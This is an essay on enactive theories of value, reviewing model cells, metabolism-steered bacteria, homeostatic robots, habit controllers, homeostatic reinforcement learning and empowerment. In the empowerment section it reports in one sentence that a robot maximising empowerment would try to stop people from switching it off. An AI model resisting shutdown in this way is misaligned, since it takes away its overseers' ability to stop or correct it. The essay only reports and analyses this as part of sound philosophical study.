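In the energy store example, the limits of 0 and 10 are simply assumed. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, find the same shortcut in much of the modelling literature. Some modellers set the limits by hand and study behaviour that respects them. Others derive limits from a simulated metabolism but leave out behaviour. Barandiaran and Egbert wanted a single model that derived the limits and also included behaviour.

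Their cell has only two quantities. A is the concentration of its catalysts, which stand for its whole metabolism, and F is the concentration of food. Two units of A and one of F react to make three units of A. The reaction can also run backwards, and A decays. With the constants they chose, A changes over time at the rate

dA/dt = F × A²/2 − 0.45 × A³/6 − A

The first term is production, the second is the backward reaction and the third is decay. If F stays at 1.4, A can remain steady at 0, at about 1.76 or at 7.57. The middle value is a tipping point. When A is 2, it grows at a rate of 0.2 and continues up to 7.57, but when A is 1.5, it shrinks at a rate of about 0.18 and continues down to 0. Barandiaran and Egbert chose constants that would give two stable states, but the tipping point follows from the reaction rates and the supply of food, not from a limit they put in at 1.76. When F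 is below about 1.09, production cannot keep up with the backward reaction and decay at any level of A, so even a cell with plenty of catalyst will decline.

The possible states of the cell fall into four regions.

| Region | If food stays at the same level | If food increases |
|---|---|---|
| Viable | The cell settles at a living level | It remains viable |
| Precarious | The cell declines towards death | It can recover if the increase comes soon enough |
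| Terminal | The cell declines towards death | Food cannot enter fast enough to save it |
| Dead | A remains at 0 | A remains at 0 |

"Precarious" here describes a state of the cell, whereas elsewhere in enactive theory it describes any process that depends on other processes to continue. A cell with A at 1.5 and F at 1.4 is in the precarious region. If F rises to 2, A starts growing at a rate of about 0.5 and the cell recovers. The model can therefore represent serious but reversible failures, which a simple boundary between life and death cannot.

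For each state in the precarious region, Barandiaran and Egbert also calculate the smallest steady increase in food that would make the cell viable again before it reached the terminal region. A cell with little food but plenty of catalyst needs only a slow increase, because it has time. A cell short of both needs a fast one. They call the whole set of these minimum increases the normative field, which replaces Di Paolo's unspecified "sufficiently close" with a number.

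To add behaviour, they let the cell swim in a space where food is most concentrated at the centre. In one version, it swims straight while the food concentration is rising and otherwise turns in a random direction. In another, it always heads directly up the gradient. They count behaviour as norm-following if its effects correlate positively with the normative field, which is a weaker requirement than adaptivity. Both versions respond to food outside the cell but not to A, so they would climb the gradient the same way whether starving or thriving.

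One can still ask who decided that the viable region is the good one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, begin with a "good set" of states for an agent and its environment. They call the agent a good regulator if the combined system can start in some state and stay in the good set forever. They regard the good set as something an observer imposes, not as a physical property of the system. Their definition would allow an observer to choose the state in which A is 0, and a dead cell would then count as a good regulator. Barandiaran and Egbert can correctly reply that chemistry separates the states that lead to survival from those that lead to death, but their calculation does not show whether survival is good.

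### Could evolution supply the values?

The main rival theory, held by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, is that the function of an organ or a behaviour is whatever natural selection favoured it for. This explains malfunction well. A heart that cannot pump is still supposed to pump, because pumping is what hearts were selected for. Barandiaran and Egbert reverse the explanation, arguing that selection favours a trait because the trait already does something for a living organism.

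Di Paolo and colleagues argue that evolution cannot build values into an animal, using the example of a mutant that seeks poison. The poison would become good for the animal only if its whole organisation changed so that it thrived on the substance, which would then be food. A patient who comes to depend on a drug shows that such a change can occur within one lifetime.

The best evolutionary answer is that inherited signals can be wrong. A signal evolved because it usually helped ancestors find what they needed and avoid harm, and in the mutant and the patient it has gone wrong. This answers both examples, because they refute only the idea that being good for an animal is nothing more than triggering an inherited signal, and an evolutionary theorist can reject that idea too.

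Other cases separate the theories better. A male honeybee dies when he mates. On the evolutionary account, mating is what he is supposed to do, but if value depends on his own viability, mating is very bad for him. The evolutionary account seems more plausible here. A cell assembled from scratch in a laboratory is a problem for the evolutionary account. The cell has no ancestors, so selection cannot have given it any functions, yet sugar might keep it alive from its first minute. The enactive account can describe the sugar as good for the cell.

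If purposes require a history of selection, a newly made machine can have only the purposes its makers give it. But if purposes depend on how a system is organised now, being manufactured does not prevent a machine from having purposes of its own.

### Steering by metabolism

An animal that relies on inherited signals is vulnerable to substances its ancestors never met. It could respond to them more appropriately if its behaviour depended on how well its metabolism was working. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) simulated bacteria whose chemotaxis, or movement towards or away from chemicals, depends on their metabolism in this way.

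Biologists had long thought that real bacteria work differently. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *Escherichia coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolise and ignores some that it can. Certain mutants did not approach a chemical they could still live on. He concluded that the bacterium responds to what its receptors detect, regardless of what the chemical does for it. This response looks very much like a built-in value. Later researchers found other mechanisms. *Azospirillum brasilense*, for instance, loses its attraction to a chemical it can no longer metabolise.

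The simulated bacteria have no receptors. Inside each one, a catalyst combines a material resource with an energy resource to make more of itself. The bacterium swims in a straight line until it tumbles, or turns in a random direction, and it tumbles more often when it has more catalyst. A poorly supplied bacterium therefore keeps travelling, while a well-supplied one tumbles so often that it stays roughly in place.

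Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these bacteria evenly over a square, and the bacteria gathered around a source of the two resources. When a different pair of usable resources was present everywhere, at half the source's peak concentration, they no longer gathered there, because they were already producing enough catalyst to stay where they were. In another experiment, Egbert and colleagues put sources in two corners and, halfway through, added a chemical that prevented the bacteria from using one of them. The bacteria left that corner but stayed at the other. They also moved away from a metabolic poison, which they could detect only through its effect on their chemistry.

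A bacterium's past could also affect what attracted it. In one set-up, the bacteria lacked an ingredient they needed to use a resource on the right. The ingredient was available only in a strip on the left, and bacteria that wandered into the strip and absorbed it were then attracted to the resource. In the last experiment, two resources increased in perpendicular directions and there was a patch of poison. Over 50 runs with 100 bacteria each, the bacteria gathered where the combination let their metabolism run well, rather than simply where either resource was most plentiful.

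Bacteria steered by their metabolism can respond appropriately to a substance that neither they nor their ancestors have met. Egbert and colleagues imagine two chemicals that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. A bacterium steered by its metabolism would approach the mixture and avoid either chemical alone, while one that relied on receptors would have to evolve special machinery to do the same. If the metabolism-steered bacterium came to depend on a drug, as the patient's metabolism did, its behaviour could change without changing an inherited signal.

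Egbert and colleagues still designed an important part of the model, the rule that more catalyst means more tumbling. If they had reversed it, the bacteria would have lingered where they were starving and swum away from food. Metabolism determines what is good for these bacteria, but something else has to connect metabolism to movement in the right way. In nature, evolution presumably does this, so the enactive account needs inherited mechanisms as well.

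Egbert and colleagues acknowledge that a simple reaction without self-production would produce much of the same behaviour. The simulated bacteria also use no energy to swim, and one with hardly any catalyst keeps going. Metabolism guides their movement but does not maintain their bodies, so the model leaves out the precariousness that is central to the theory.

*E. coli* and *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* both seem to steer by their surroundings and by their own metabolism. Using another simple model, Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found that bacteria responding only to their surroundings failed to prolong their survival in some situations, while bacteria responding only to their metabolism failed in others. A simple switch between the two responses was enough to combine them effectively. A bacterium might need receptors as well as a sensitivity to its own metabolism because it cannot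 detect a poison through its metabolism until the poison has begun to work.

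## Can anything other than metabolism generate values?

Robots and computer programs do not metabolise. If only metabolism can generate values, they cannot have values of their own, however well they adapt. The enactive definition of value leaves the question open, because it requires a self-sustaining process but does not require that process to be chemical.

Di Paolo and colleagues see two ways in which something other than metabolism might generate values. It might do so alongside metabolism in a living body, which raises the questions of how the new values relate to survival and what happens when the two conflict. Or it might do so without a living body, in which case it is unclear where the purpose would come from and whose values they would be. They do not claim to know the answers, and they describe their views on the whole subject as "thoughts in progress".

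### Many selves in one organism

Varela called the organism a "meshwork of selfless selves" because he thought several processes in an animal each maintain an identity, and none is a central self in charge of the rest. Metabolism maintains the cell. The immune system maintains the many-celled body as a unit, partly by distinguishing the body's own molecules from foreign ones, and the nervous system maintains stable ways of perceiving and moving. Varela also allowed for other identities, from self-replicating molecules to groups of organisms and the social selves that people form through language.

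Di Paolo and colleagues illustrate the social self with someone who goes on a diet or decides to put up with a painful yoga class. The person sets an aim that the body did not already have, and the hungry or aching body may resist. Only a living person can diet, so the aim depends on metabolism, but metabolism does not determine it.

Varela did not explain how these identities combine into one animal or person, and Di Paolo and colleagues think his phrase avoids the problem. This is a serious gap in a theory of value. If a situation is always good or bad for a particular system, and a body contains several systems, the same event may be good for one and bad for another, and the theory does not yet determine whether it is good for the animal.

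### The distance between a need and its satisfaction

Di Paolo and colleagues also arrange living things on a scale, taking the upper part of it from Jonas.

| Stage | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-production | The system rebuilds itself, so events can be good or bad for it | A cell that cannot respond to danger |
| Adaptivity | It detects a drift towards death and adjusts its internal workings | A sulphur bacterium surviving without oxygen |
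| Agency | It also acts on its surroundings | A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient |
| Animal life | It perceives distant things and can desire or fear them | A fox stalking a hare |
| Human life | It forms images, including one of itself, and can tell truth from falsehood | A person unhappy with the life they lead |

In more complex organisms, more steps separate a need from its satisfaction. A cell surrounded by sugar absorbs it on contact, while a fox has to spend energy on a hunt that may fail. This makes the fox's life riskier, but many more things can matter to it, including things with no immediate benefit to its metabolism.

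The bacterium that swims towards saccharin shows an early form of this freedom. It responds to a sign of food before it gets any food, and the sign can be false. A cell that only absorbs molecules cannot make this mistake, because a molecule either enters its reactions or does not. Di Paolo and colleagues conclude that the swimming bacterium has given significance to something with no immediate bearing on its metabolism.

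They add that the bacterium's meanings still rest entirely on consequences for its metabolism. It has a new sign of something that was already good for it. For values to become independent of survival, something would have to become good for an animal without being even an indirect or mistaken way of staying alive. Di Paolo and colleagues do not say at which stage this happens. They think values changed gradually, and not necessarily at the same time as major changes in bodily structure, such as the origin of multicellular life.

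### Values in conflict

Smoking seems to be a value independent of metabolism. Metabolism may explain the mechanisms of addiction, but Di Paolo and colleagues deny that this makes smoking about survival in the way that breathing is. They also mention two sharper conflicts. When someone takes an overdose of sleeping pills to die, the body still works to stay alive. In an autoimmune disease, the body attacks itself, to the person's dismay.

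Weber took the opposing view in a 2003 book. As Di Paolo and colleagues read him, everything of value to an organism ultimately derives from metabolic value, which he calls existential value. They accept that this may describe simple organisms well enough, but reject it where several levels of value conflict.

Weber's view can explain the smoker better than they allow. Nicotine acts on parts of the brain that normally reinforce eating and other useful behaviour, so a cigarette could be to a person what saccharin is to the bacterium, a false sign of something good for survival. The autoimmune case does not require a second kind of value either. Immune cells that destroy healthy tissue are bad for the body because they threaten its survival. There would be a conflict of values only if the attack were good for the immune system, but the immune system cannot outlive the body.

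The overdose is harder for Weber to explain because the person has judged that it would be better not to live. Whether or not that judgement is sound, it relies on some standard other than survival. Weber could call this a malfunction, but that explanation is much less plausible for people who risk their lives for their children or for a cause.

Jonas called survival "the mother-value of all values", and *The Enactive Approach to Habits* (2019), a paper on bad habits and addiction, tries to keep survival central without reducing everything to it. The paper argues that habits must stay within the limits set by metabolism, but that these limits allow many ways of living, and that habits can introduce their own norms. For example, a smoker's metabolism does not require a morning cigarette, but once smoking is a habit, missing that cigarette violates a norm set by the habit.

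All these values belong to living people, so they do not show that a machine could have any. But even if a habit needs a living body to exist, survival may not determine what counts as success or failure for the habit. If so, a similar self-sustaining pattern might generate norms in a body that is not alive. Enactive researchers have built simple models of such patterns, and for each one we can ask what would be lost if the pattern ended, and for whom.

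### A robot that recovers from swapped sensors

People can adjust to major changes in their senses. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues reported that blind people could learn to perceive visually when a camera's images reached them as patterns of touch on the skin. Di Paolo and colleagues doubt that any inherited value mechanism could have given those touches their visual meaning. People have also adapted to spectacles that distort their vision. Di Paolo set out to reproduce a 1962 experiment of this kind in a minimal form, according to *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes*, a later paper that builds on his work.

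Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000) described a simulated robot that had to approach a series of lights. It had two wheels, and light sensors on the left and right. Each of its neurons had a target range of activity, and a neuron's connections changed only while its activity was outside that range. Di Paolo took the idea from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, whose homeostat was a machine that changed its own settings until its variables returned within limits. Di Paolo used artificial evolution to select robots for approaching lights and for keeping their neurons within range.

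Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, give the learning rule for a later version of the model:

Δw = η × z₁ × p(z₂)

Here Δw is the change in the strength of a connection, z₁ is the activity of the sending neuron, z₂ is the activity of the receiving neuron, and η is a constant that artificial evolution sets. The factor p is 0 while z₂ is within range, so the connection does not change. If z₂ rises above its range and p becomes −0.5, then with z₁ at 0.8 and η at 0.1, the connection's strength falls by 0.04, which tends to bring the receiving neuron's activity back down. The rule resembles the one for value systems, but p depends only on the receiving neuron's activity, not on a separate signal of success.

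Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, a change that the robots had never met during evolution. A light on the left now registered on the right, and the robots lost their ability to approach lights. They recovered in the following way:

1. The swap changed the signals reaching the neurons, and in most cases some neurons left their target ranges.
2. The connections of those neurons began to change, and the robot's behaviour changed with them.
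3. This went on until the robot hit on a way of moving that kept its neurons within range.
4. Evolution had linked staying within range to approaching lights, so the robot was usually approaching lights again by the time its connections settled.

Recovery took a long time. Robots also recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors. But Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) acknowledge in *Toward Spinozist Robotics* that a network can regain its internal balance without regaining the behaviour.

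Di Paolo and colleagues describe the internal balance as "a minimal case of a self-sustained identity" and infer that light has positive value for the robot. Losing the light threatens the balance, and the robot changes until it has recovered both. The robot avoids a practical difficulty with built-in value systems because it has no separate value signal whose meaning could drift.

The experiment gives much weaker support to the claim that light matters to the robot. Light helps to keep the neurons within range only because Di Paolo's fitness score rewarded robots that combined light seeking with internal balance. If he had rewarded them for avoiding light, the same kind of neurons would presumably have led the robot back to the dark after a swap. Di Paolo and Iizuka concede something similar about their later model, noting that the causal links between internal needs and behaviour are much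 tighter in an organism. An animal's foraging, for example, feeds the metabolism that powers it.

If the robot never regained its balance, it would lose only one pattern of activity, which it does not need in order to exist. Its neurons would keep firing, its connections would keep changing, and its wheels and sensors would remain intact.

### Preferences without a motivation module

Animals and people pursue different goals at different times. Di Paolo and Iizuka observe that a goal normally lapses once someone reaches it or gives up, and that the person may then be open for a while to whatever comes along. In their example, someone puts down a page, hears a car horn, looks out of the window and notices that the garden needs work. Robots evolved to seek a target, by contrast, tend to stay around it once they arrive.

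Di Paolo and Iizuka think it is a mistake to try to give an agent values by adding a part that sets its goals, and they built such an agent to show why. The agent moves from side to side beneath falling objects. At first, an outside signal determined which objects it should catch, circles if the signal was 0 and diamonds if it was 1, and the best agents succeeded more than 85% of the time. Di Paolo and Iizuka then replaced the signal with a circuit of two neurons. The circuit oscillates until an object comes into view, then settles at a high or low level depending on where it was in its cycle. The agent now catches circles at some times and avoids them at others, so an observer might call it capricious.

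Di Paolo and Iizuka object that the circuit could be in another room, controlling the agent remotely. Location alone cannot be the problem, since one can imagine linking two parts of a brain by radio without making either part external to the system. Their better point is that the agent counts as one system only because its designers say so. The designers added the circuit to a network that already worked, and neither part needs the other to keep going.

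Iizuka and Di Paolo wanted to model a preference not located in any one part of the agent. They define a preference as how strongly an agent keeps to a choice, and measure it by how well the choice withstands disturbance. Their robot has separate sensors for two kinds of light, A and B, and each of its neurons has two target ranges. Artificial evolution rewarded robots for approaching A with their neurons in one set of ranges and B with their neurons in the other, without favouring either light.

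The evolved robots then faced both lights at once, in new positions each time. In one series of 100 presentations, a robot went to B for the first 25, then to A for about 35, and then switched again. To test how much its choice depended on the lights' positions, the experimenters restarted it from its internal state at several points in the series and varied the directions of the lights. From its state at presentation 20, it went to B almost wherever the lights were, and from its state at presentation 50, it nearly always went to A. At presentations 25 and 95, its choice depended on where the lights were.

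In another test, they swapped the two lights while the robot was approaching A. If the robot was still far away, it changed course and followed A. If it was already close, it carried on to B, which now stood where A had been. Both the robot's internal state and its surroundings therefore affected the choice.

Iizuka and Di Paolo connect the model with Spinoza's doctrine that each thing "strives to persevere in its being". They admit that the doctrine fits simple living systems better than complex ones, and that autoimmune disease is a difficulty for Spinoza's related claim that only an external cause can destroy a thing. To apply the doctrine to a robot, they call a system "in tension" when its state leads to changes in its own organisation, and "satisfied" when its state leaves that organisation unchanged. A system can be satisfied in this sense without anything going well. A robot with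 its power switched off would qualify, because none of its connections would change. Iizuka and Di Paolo say that the terms need not imply a purpose yet.

When the robot stops preferring B, it starts to prefer A and is no worse off. Even if the preference itself counts as lost, nothing in the model suggests that the loss is bad for anything. Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that the robot is "not yet" autonomous, because its target ranges are arbitrary and never change, and much of it, including its body, is not precarious. They think it would be better if the ranges developed from the robot's own history.

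### Habits that keep themselves going

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, rely on the robot's history instead of target ranges. They treat a habit as a pattern of sensing and moving that becomes more likely each time the robot performs it. They compare it to a trail that walkers wear through grass. The bare strip attracts more walkers, who keep the grass from growing back.

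In their model, a record of the robot's past behaviour corresponds to the grass. If a robot has one light sensor and one motor, its state is two numbers, such as a light reading of 0.6 and a motor speed of 0.2. The controller stores such states along with how the sensor reading and motor speed were changing at the time. If the motor was speeding up, the controller will tend to speed it up again when the robot returns to a similar state. Behaviour the robot has performed often and recently has the most influence. The controller has no reward signal or measure of success.

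Egbert and Barandiaran connected this controller to simulated robots in one- and two-dimensional surroundings. Under certain conditions, self-sustaining patterns of behaviour formed, spanning the controller, the robot's body and its surroundings. A habit of circling a lamp, for example, would need the lamp as well as the stored record.

*Bringing Forth Within* (2020) explains that a habit needs suitable surroundings and a certain rate of repetition, so some actions help it persist and others do not. These limits of viability do not come from metabolism or from a task set by an experimenter, so the habit can succeed or fail by its own standard. The habit also comes closer to the enactive definition of value than the robots with target ranges do, because the behaviour and the record behind it sustain each other.

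But the trail in the grass will also disappear if people stop using it, and few would say that walkers are good for the trail in the way that sugar is good for a bacterium. The trail also can't do anything to attract walkers when it is becoming overgrown. The modelled habit has a similar limitation. The record tends to return the robot to its usual course after a small disturbance, but the controller can't detect that a habit is dying out and revive it. Like the cell that dies without responding to its falling energy store, the habit is robust but not adaptive. If the habit ends, the robot remains and can form another.

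### Losing a way of life

Di Paolo, Barandiaran and others have extended the idea from single habits to a sensorimotor account of agency, in which an agent's identity can consist of a network of habits that support one another. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asked whether habits could count as identities beyond the organism. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022) applies the idea to robotics with a habit-based controller, and suggests that habits might be as basic to behaviour as cells are to biology.

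*Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* (2020) explains how such a network could give rise to norms. People often prefer one way of doing something to others that work equally well, because it is habitual and comfortable. Their habits also affect which opportunities they take. Someone who cycles to work, for instance, gets up early and keeps the bicycle in good condition. Each habit makes the others easier to maintain, and taking a job in a distant town could end all of them.

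Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, use relations of this kind to explain what makes an action a mistake. Their main case is the A-not-B error, in which an infant repeatedly retrieves a toy that an experimenter has hidden at place A. The experimenter then hides the toy at B while the infant watches, and many infants under a year old still reach for A. This does not endanger the infant, so survival does not explain why it is a mistake. Barandiaran and Rama locate the mistake in a lack of coordination among the infant's own goals and ways of acting, since the practised reach interferes with getting the toy. They offer this as an alternative to defining error by what natural selection favoured.

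Their explanation works only if the infant really has the goal of getting the toy, but it could seem to apply to machines that have no goals of their own. Some robot vacuum cleaners back away from a black rug because their sensors register it as a drop. The cleaning routine and the safety routine clash, but neither needs the other to continue, and both remain intact even if the rug stays dirty. An enactive theorist can exclude the vacuum cleaner on those grounds, but it would be harder to exclude a robot whose habits did depend on one another.

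The human version of the argument is the most persuasive. A pianist who permanently loses the use of one hand may be in no danger of dying, but she can lose her work and much of her sense of who she is. Weber's view that this matters only through its effect on her metabolism is hard to believe. It is also clear who has suffered the loss, because the pianist is still there after her playing has ended. If a robot's network of habits broke down, its body and controller would still be there too, but nothing in these models suggests that they would be worse off. The loss would have to be to the network itself. Even then, the robot's owner might restore the network from a saved copy, which nobody can do for a dead cell.

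Di Paolo and Iizuka think researchers may be able to create artificial autonomy without building an artificial cell. They expect any identity in a robot like theirs to lie in the combined activity of its neurons, sensors and movements. But they see a difficulty with a self-sustaining set of chemical reactions that produce their own catalysts. Any reaction either belongs to the set or does not, but the set has not built itself a body, so it is hard to say what would be acting. They write that whether higher levels of identity can exist without physical self-construction is "still an open question".

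## Can a formula for internal reward supply an agent's own values?

Engineers can already write and run a formula that calculates reward from an agent's own condition, without first settling what counts as an identity. An ordinary reward signal measures what an agent has achieved for someone else, such as finding a short route across a city. The newer formulas measure how well supplied the agent is, how much it is still able to do, or how normal its present state is for something of its kind.

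### Reward as relief from need

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce drives, which arise when the body departs from its best state. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin built this idea into reinforcement learning in 2011. According to *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), this addressed a gap in the standard theory, which describes how an agent learns from rewards but leaves the modeller to decide, more or less arbitrarily, which outcomes earn them.

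Keramati and Gutkin start from homeostasis, the process of keeping internal variables such as energy or temperature near a target. They define drive as the distance between the agent's internal state and its targets, and reward as the fall in drive. Their general formula leaves two exponents open. With both set at 2, an agent that has an energy store E and a water store W, each with a target of 10, follows these rules:

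drive = √[(10 − E)² + (10 − W)²]

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose that a portion of food adds 3 units of energy and no water.

| Energy and water before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9 | 4.12 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| 9 and 9 | 1.41 | 2.24 | −0.82 |
| 6 and 4 | 7.21 | 6.08 | 1.13 |

The food is good for the hungry agent in the first row but bad for the nearly full agent in the second, because it takes that agent's energy store past its target. The third agent is just as hungry as the first but also very thirsty, and the same food is worth less than half as much to it. Yoshida and colleagues report that experimenters have observed this kind of competition between needs in animals.

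The formula also makes the agent cautious. When it has 6 units of energy and 9 of water, a guaranteed 2 units of energy earns a reward of 1.89. An even chance of 4 units or nothing supplies the same energy on average, but its average reward is 1.56.

A learning agent adds up rewards over time, and usually gives less weight to those that come later. If a reward keeps a fraction γ of its weight for each step of delay, and the agent eventually reaches its targets, the sum works out as

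total reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of later drives

The agent cannot change its starting drive, so the only way to earn more is to spend less time far from its targets. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, an agent with a drive of 4 earns 4 by satisfying it immediately and 3.6 by waiting one step. With γ at 1, it would earn 4 however long it waited, provided it eventually satisfied the drive. Keramati and Gutkin's proof that maximising reward keeps the body near its targets therefore holds only if γ is below 1.

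An agent trained in this way can accept a larger deviation now to avoid a worse one later. Yoshida and colleagues compare this to a fever, in which the body lets its temperature rise while it fights an infection. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a bell rings before the surroundings turn cold. At first the simulated animal's temperature drops on every trial. With practice the animal starts shivering at the bell, which warms it in advance, and its temperature settles near the target of about 35.5. It does not shiver without the bell.

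Naoto Yoshida and others have since applied the method to agents in simulated bodies that receive camera images and control their own movements. These agents learned to move their whole bodies without being rewarded for movement, because they could not satisfy their needs where they were. The method has also worked on real robots. Adding a reward for curiosity can help such agents explore.

In Keramati and Gutkin's original version, an agent's internal state didn't change while it did nothing, so it could eat until it reached its targets and then rest there forever. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) made the internal state drift continuously, whether or not the agent acts. Their agent also gets tired and has to rest. It senses how far each variable is from its target, but has to learn from scratch,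 by acting, how its body responds to food and effort. In their simulations, it learned to behave in ways that helped it survive.

This fits the enactive definition of value in one respect, because the worth of food depends on the agent's state. But a person set the limit of 10 in the example above, whereas the reaction rates in Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell determined which states led to death. If that person had chosen 5 instead, the agent would learn to refuse food when it had 6 units of energy, and nothing in the formula would make this a mistake.

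On a physical robot, a target can be wrong in a more serious way, since a robot that keeps its battery nearly empty will sooner or later stop. Yoshida and colleagues mention that drive can be interpreted as reflecting the chances of survival in each internal state. On that interpretation, a designer could measure the targets instead of choosing them, but would still have to decide which variables to include. An agent with no variable for wear could keep its energy and water exactly on target while its joints failed.

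### Exposing a network to its own mistakes

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues think a machine's internal variables should affect how well the machine works. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) object that earlier homeostatic robots, including Di Paolo's light-seekers, only kept arbitrary quantities within a range, and that the robots' actions did not affect their ability to operate.

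In a 2019 paper on soft robotics, Kingson Man and Damasio proposed machines that regulate their own condition, with something like feelings to motivate them and help them evaluate their behaviour. They expected this to make the machines more adaptable. Soft materials suit the idea because they stretch and tear, so what a soft robot touches can change its condition.

The 2022 experiment has no body. A neural network learns to read handwritten digits, and its learning rate, which sets how far each example changes its connections, starts at 0.005. Digits from 5 to 9 act as stimulants that raise the rate by 0.0005, and digits from 0 to 4 as sedatives that lower it by the same amount. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network can accept or refuse one of these effects:

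1. It labels the current digit, and the label determines which effect is on offer.
2. It trains one copy of itself on recent images at the altered rate, and another at the current rate.
3. If the first copy classifies those images more accurately, the network adopts the altered rate.

Man and colleagues made the task unstable by repeatedly choosing two digits and swapping their labels, so that, for example, every picture of a 0 now counted as a 9. With no swaps, a network with a constant learning rate did best. The self-adjusting network was only slightly worse, and stayed close up to about 10 swaps per pass through the training images. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the constant network's performance fell almost to chance, while the self-adjusting network kept improving.

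The network adapts well, but it is less clear how much vulnerability contributed. The network raised its learning rate when swaps were frequent and rarely lowered it again, so a higher constant rate might have had some of the same benefit. Man and colleagues also did not compare the network with Adam, a standard method that automatically adjusts the size of learning steps.

Mistakes are also less dangerous to the network than they sound. Man and colleagues compare it to someone who must tell coffee from beer and sometimes needs a drink to regulate their alertness. A person who mistakes beer for coffee still gets the alcohol. In their published pseudocode, however, the effect depends on the label the network assigns. If the network misreads a 9 as a 4, it tests a lower learning rate and gets that lower rate if it accepts the change.

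The learning rate affects the network's performance, so it is less arbitrary than the target ranges in the light-seeking robots. But if the rate fell to zero, the network would keep all its connections and merely stop learning. Its designers decided which digits stimulate and which sedate, and supplied the labels used to measure its accuracy.

### Keeping options open

Empowerment avoids targets altogether. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it senses afterwards. In symbols,

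empowerment = max I(S; A)

where A is the action and S is the later sensor reading. I(S; A) is their mutual information, the number of bits that the reading reveals about which action came before it. The maximum is over all the ways of mixing the available actions. The agent does not have to act in the mixture that gives the maximum, because empowerment measures what it could do.

If every action has a definite result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce. Suppose a robot on a grid can step in four directions or stay put, and its sensor shows its position.

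| Robot's situation | Results within one move | Empowerment | Results within two moves | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Against a wall | 4 | 2 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Dead | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

In the corner, two of the four steps run into a wall and leave the robot where it was, the same result as staying put. A robot that tries to increase its empowerment will therefore leave the corner, although nobody has specified that corners are bad. Empowerment also drops to 0 if the position sensor breaks, because the robot can no longer detect any effect of its movements.

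In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge respond to Froese and Ziemke's two design principles for enactive AI by arguing that empowerment is a truly intrinsic value function. The formula does not specify a task or require anyone to label certain sensor readings as food or danger. An agent can calculate its empowerment from local knowledge of how its actions change its sensations, and the formula still applies if the agent's body changes.

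They then connect empowerment with survival. An agent needs energy and materials from its surroundings, so it must be able to affect them and perceive the result. An agent that loses this ability completely can't recover without help, so they propose defining death as zero empowerment. Death can't be defined by energy level, because somebody can switch off a robot with a full battery. They note that a robot designed to maintain its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off.

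Maintaining empowerment also preserves the ability to go on maintaining it. Guckelsberger and Salge compare this circularity to autopoiesis, and claim that a system that keeps its empowerment above zero achieves the closure that enactive theory requires. They think it satisfies adaptivity as well. In their example, an agent crosses a narrow bridge in a strong wind. It may be unharmed at every point on the bridge, but near the edge it is more likely to end up in a state where it can do nothing. Its empowerment is therefore lower there, which gives it a reason to keep away. In a 2014 simulation, agents that maximised empowerment survived severe energy shortages without being given a definition of death.

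Guckelsberger and Salge accept that maximising empowerment does not make an agent's existence precarious, and can only help maintain an existence that already is. This is a large concession, because a system can easily have empowerment when nothing is at stake for it. A thermostat that can turn the heating on or off and later measure the temperature has up to 1 bit of empowerment. An engineer could program it to protect that bit, but the thermostat would remain intact even if someone disconnected the boiler and reduced its empowerment to zero.

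The link with death is also looser than Guckelsberger and Salge suggest. A patient under a general anaesthetic has no empowerment for an hour and normally wakes up. Someone who has swallowed a slow poison has as many options in the next minute as anyone else. Guckelsberger and Salge could reply that empowerment gives the right result in both cases if it is calculated over a long enough period, since the patient will regain options and the poisoned person will lose them. But then the result depends on the length of that period, which the designer chooses. If the only food on the grid is in a corner, a robot that looks one move ahead will stay away from it until it starves.

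For a longer calculation, the agent needs to know more about the world. To compare its options, it has to predict the results of actions it does not take. Most researchers have given the agent a model of the world, although Guckelsberger and Salge mention later work in which a neural network learned from experience to act as if it were maximising empowerment.

The formula also doesn't specify whose options count. It works for any division between an agent and its surroundings, so one could apply it to a robot's arm, the whole robot, or the robot and its owner together. Guckelsberger and Salge assume that something has already established the boundary, and say it is unclear whether an agent that maximises empowerment would maintain one. A robot with a more precise sensor can also have more empowerment than another robot in the same place with identical needs.

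### Acting to stay in expected states

Active inference comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which begins with the observation that a living thing occupies only a few of the states it could be in. Fish are nearly always in water, and a healthy person's body temperature is nearly always close to 37 degrees. In this theory, a state is surprising if it is improbable for a creature of that kind, whatever the creature feels about it. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the state's probability, so a state with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of 6.6 bits.

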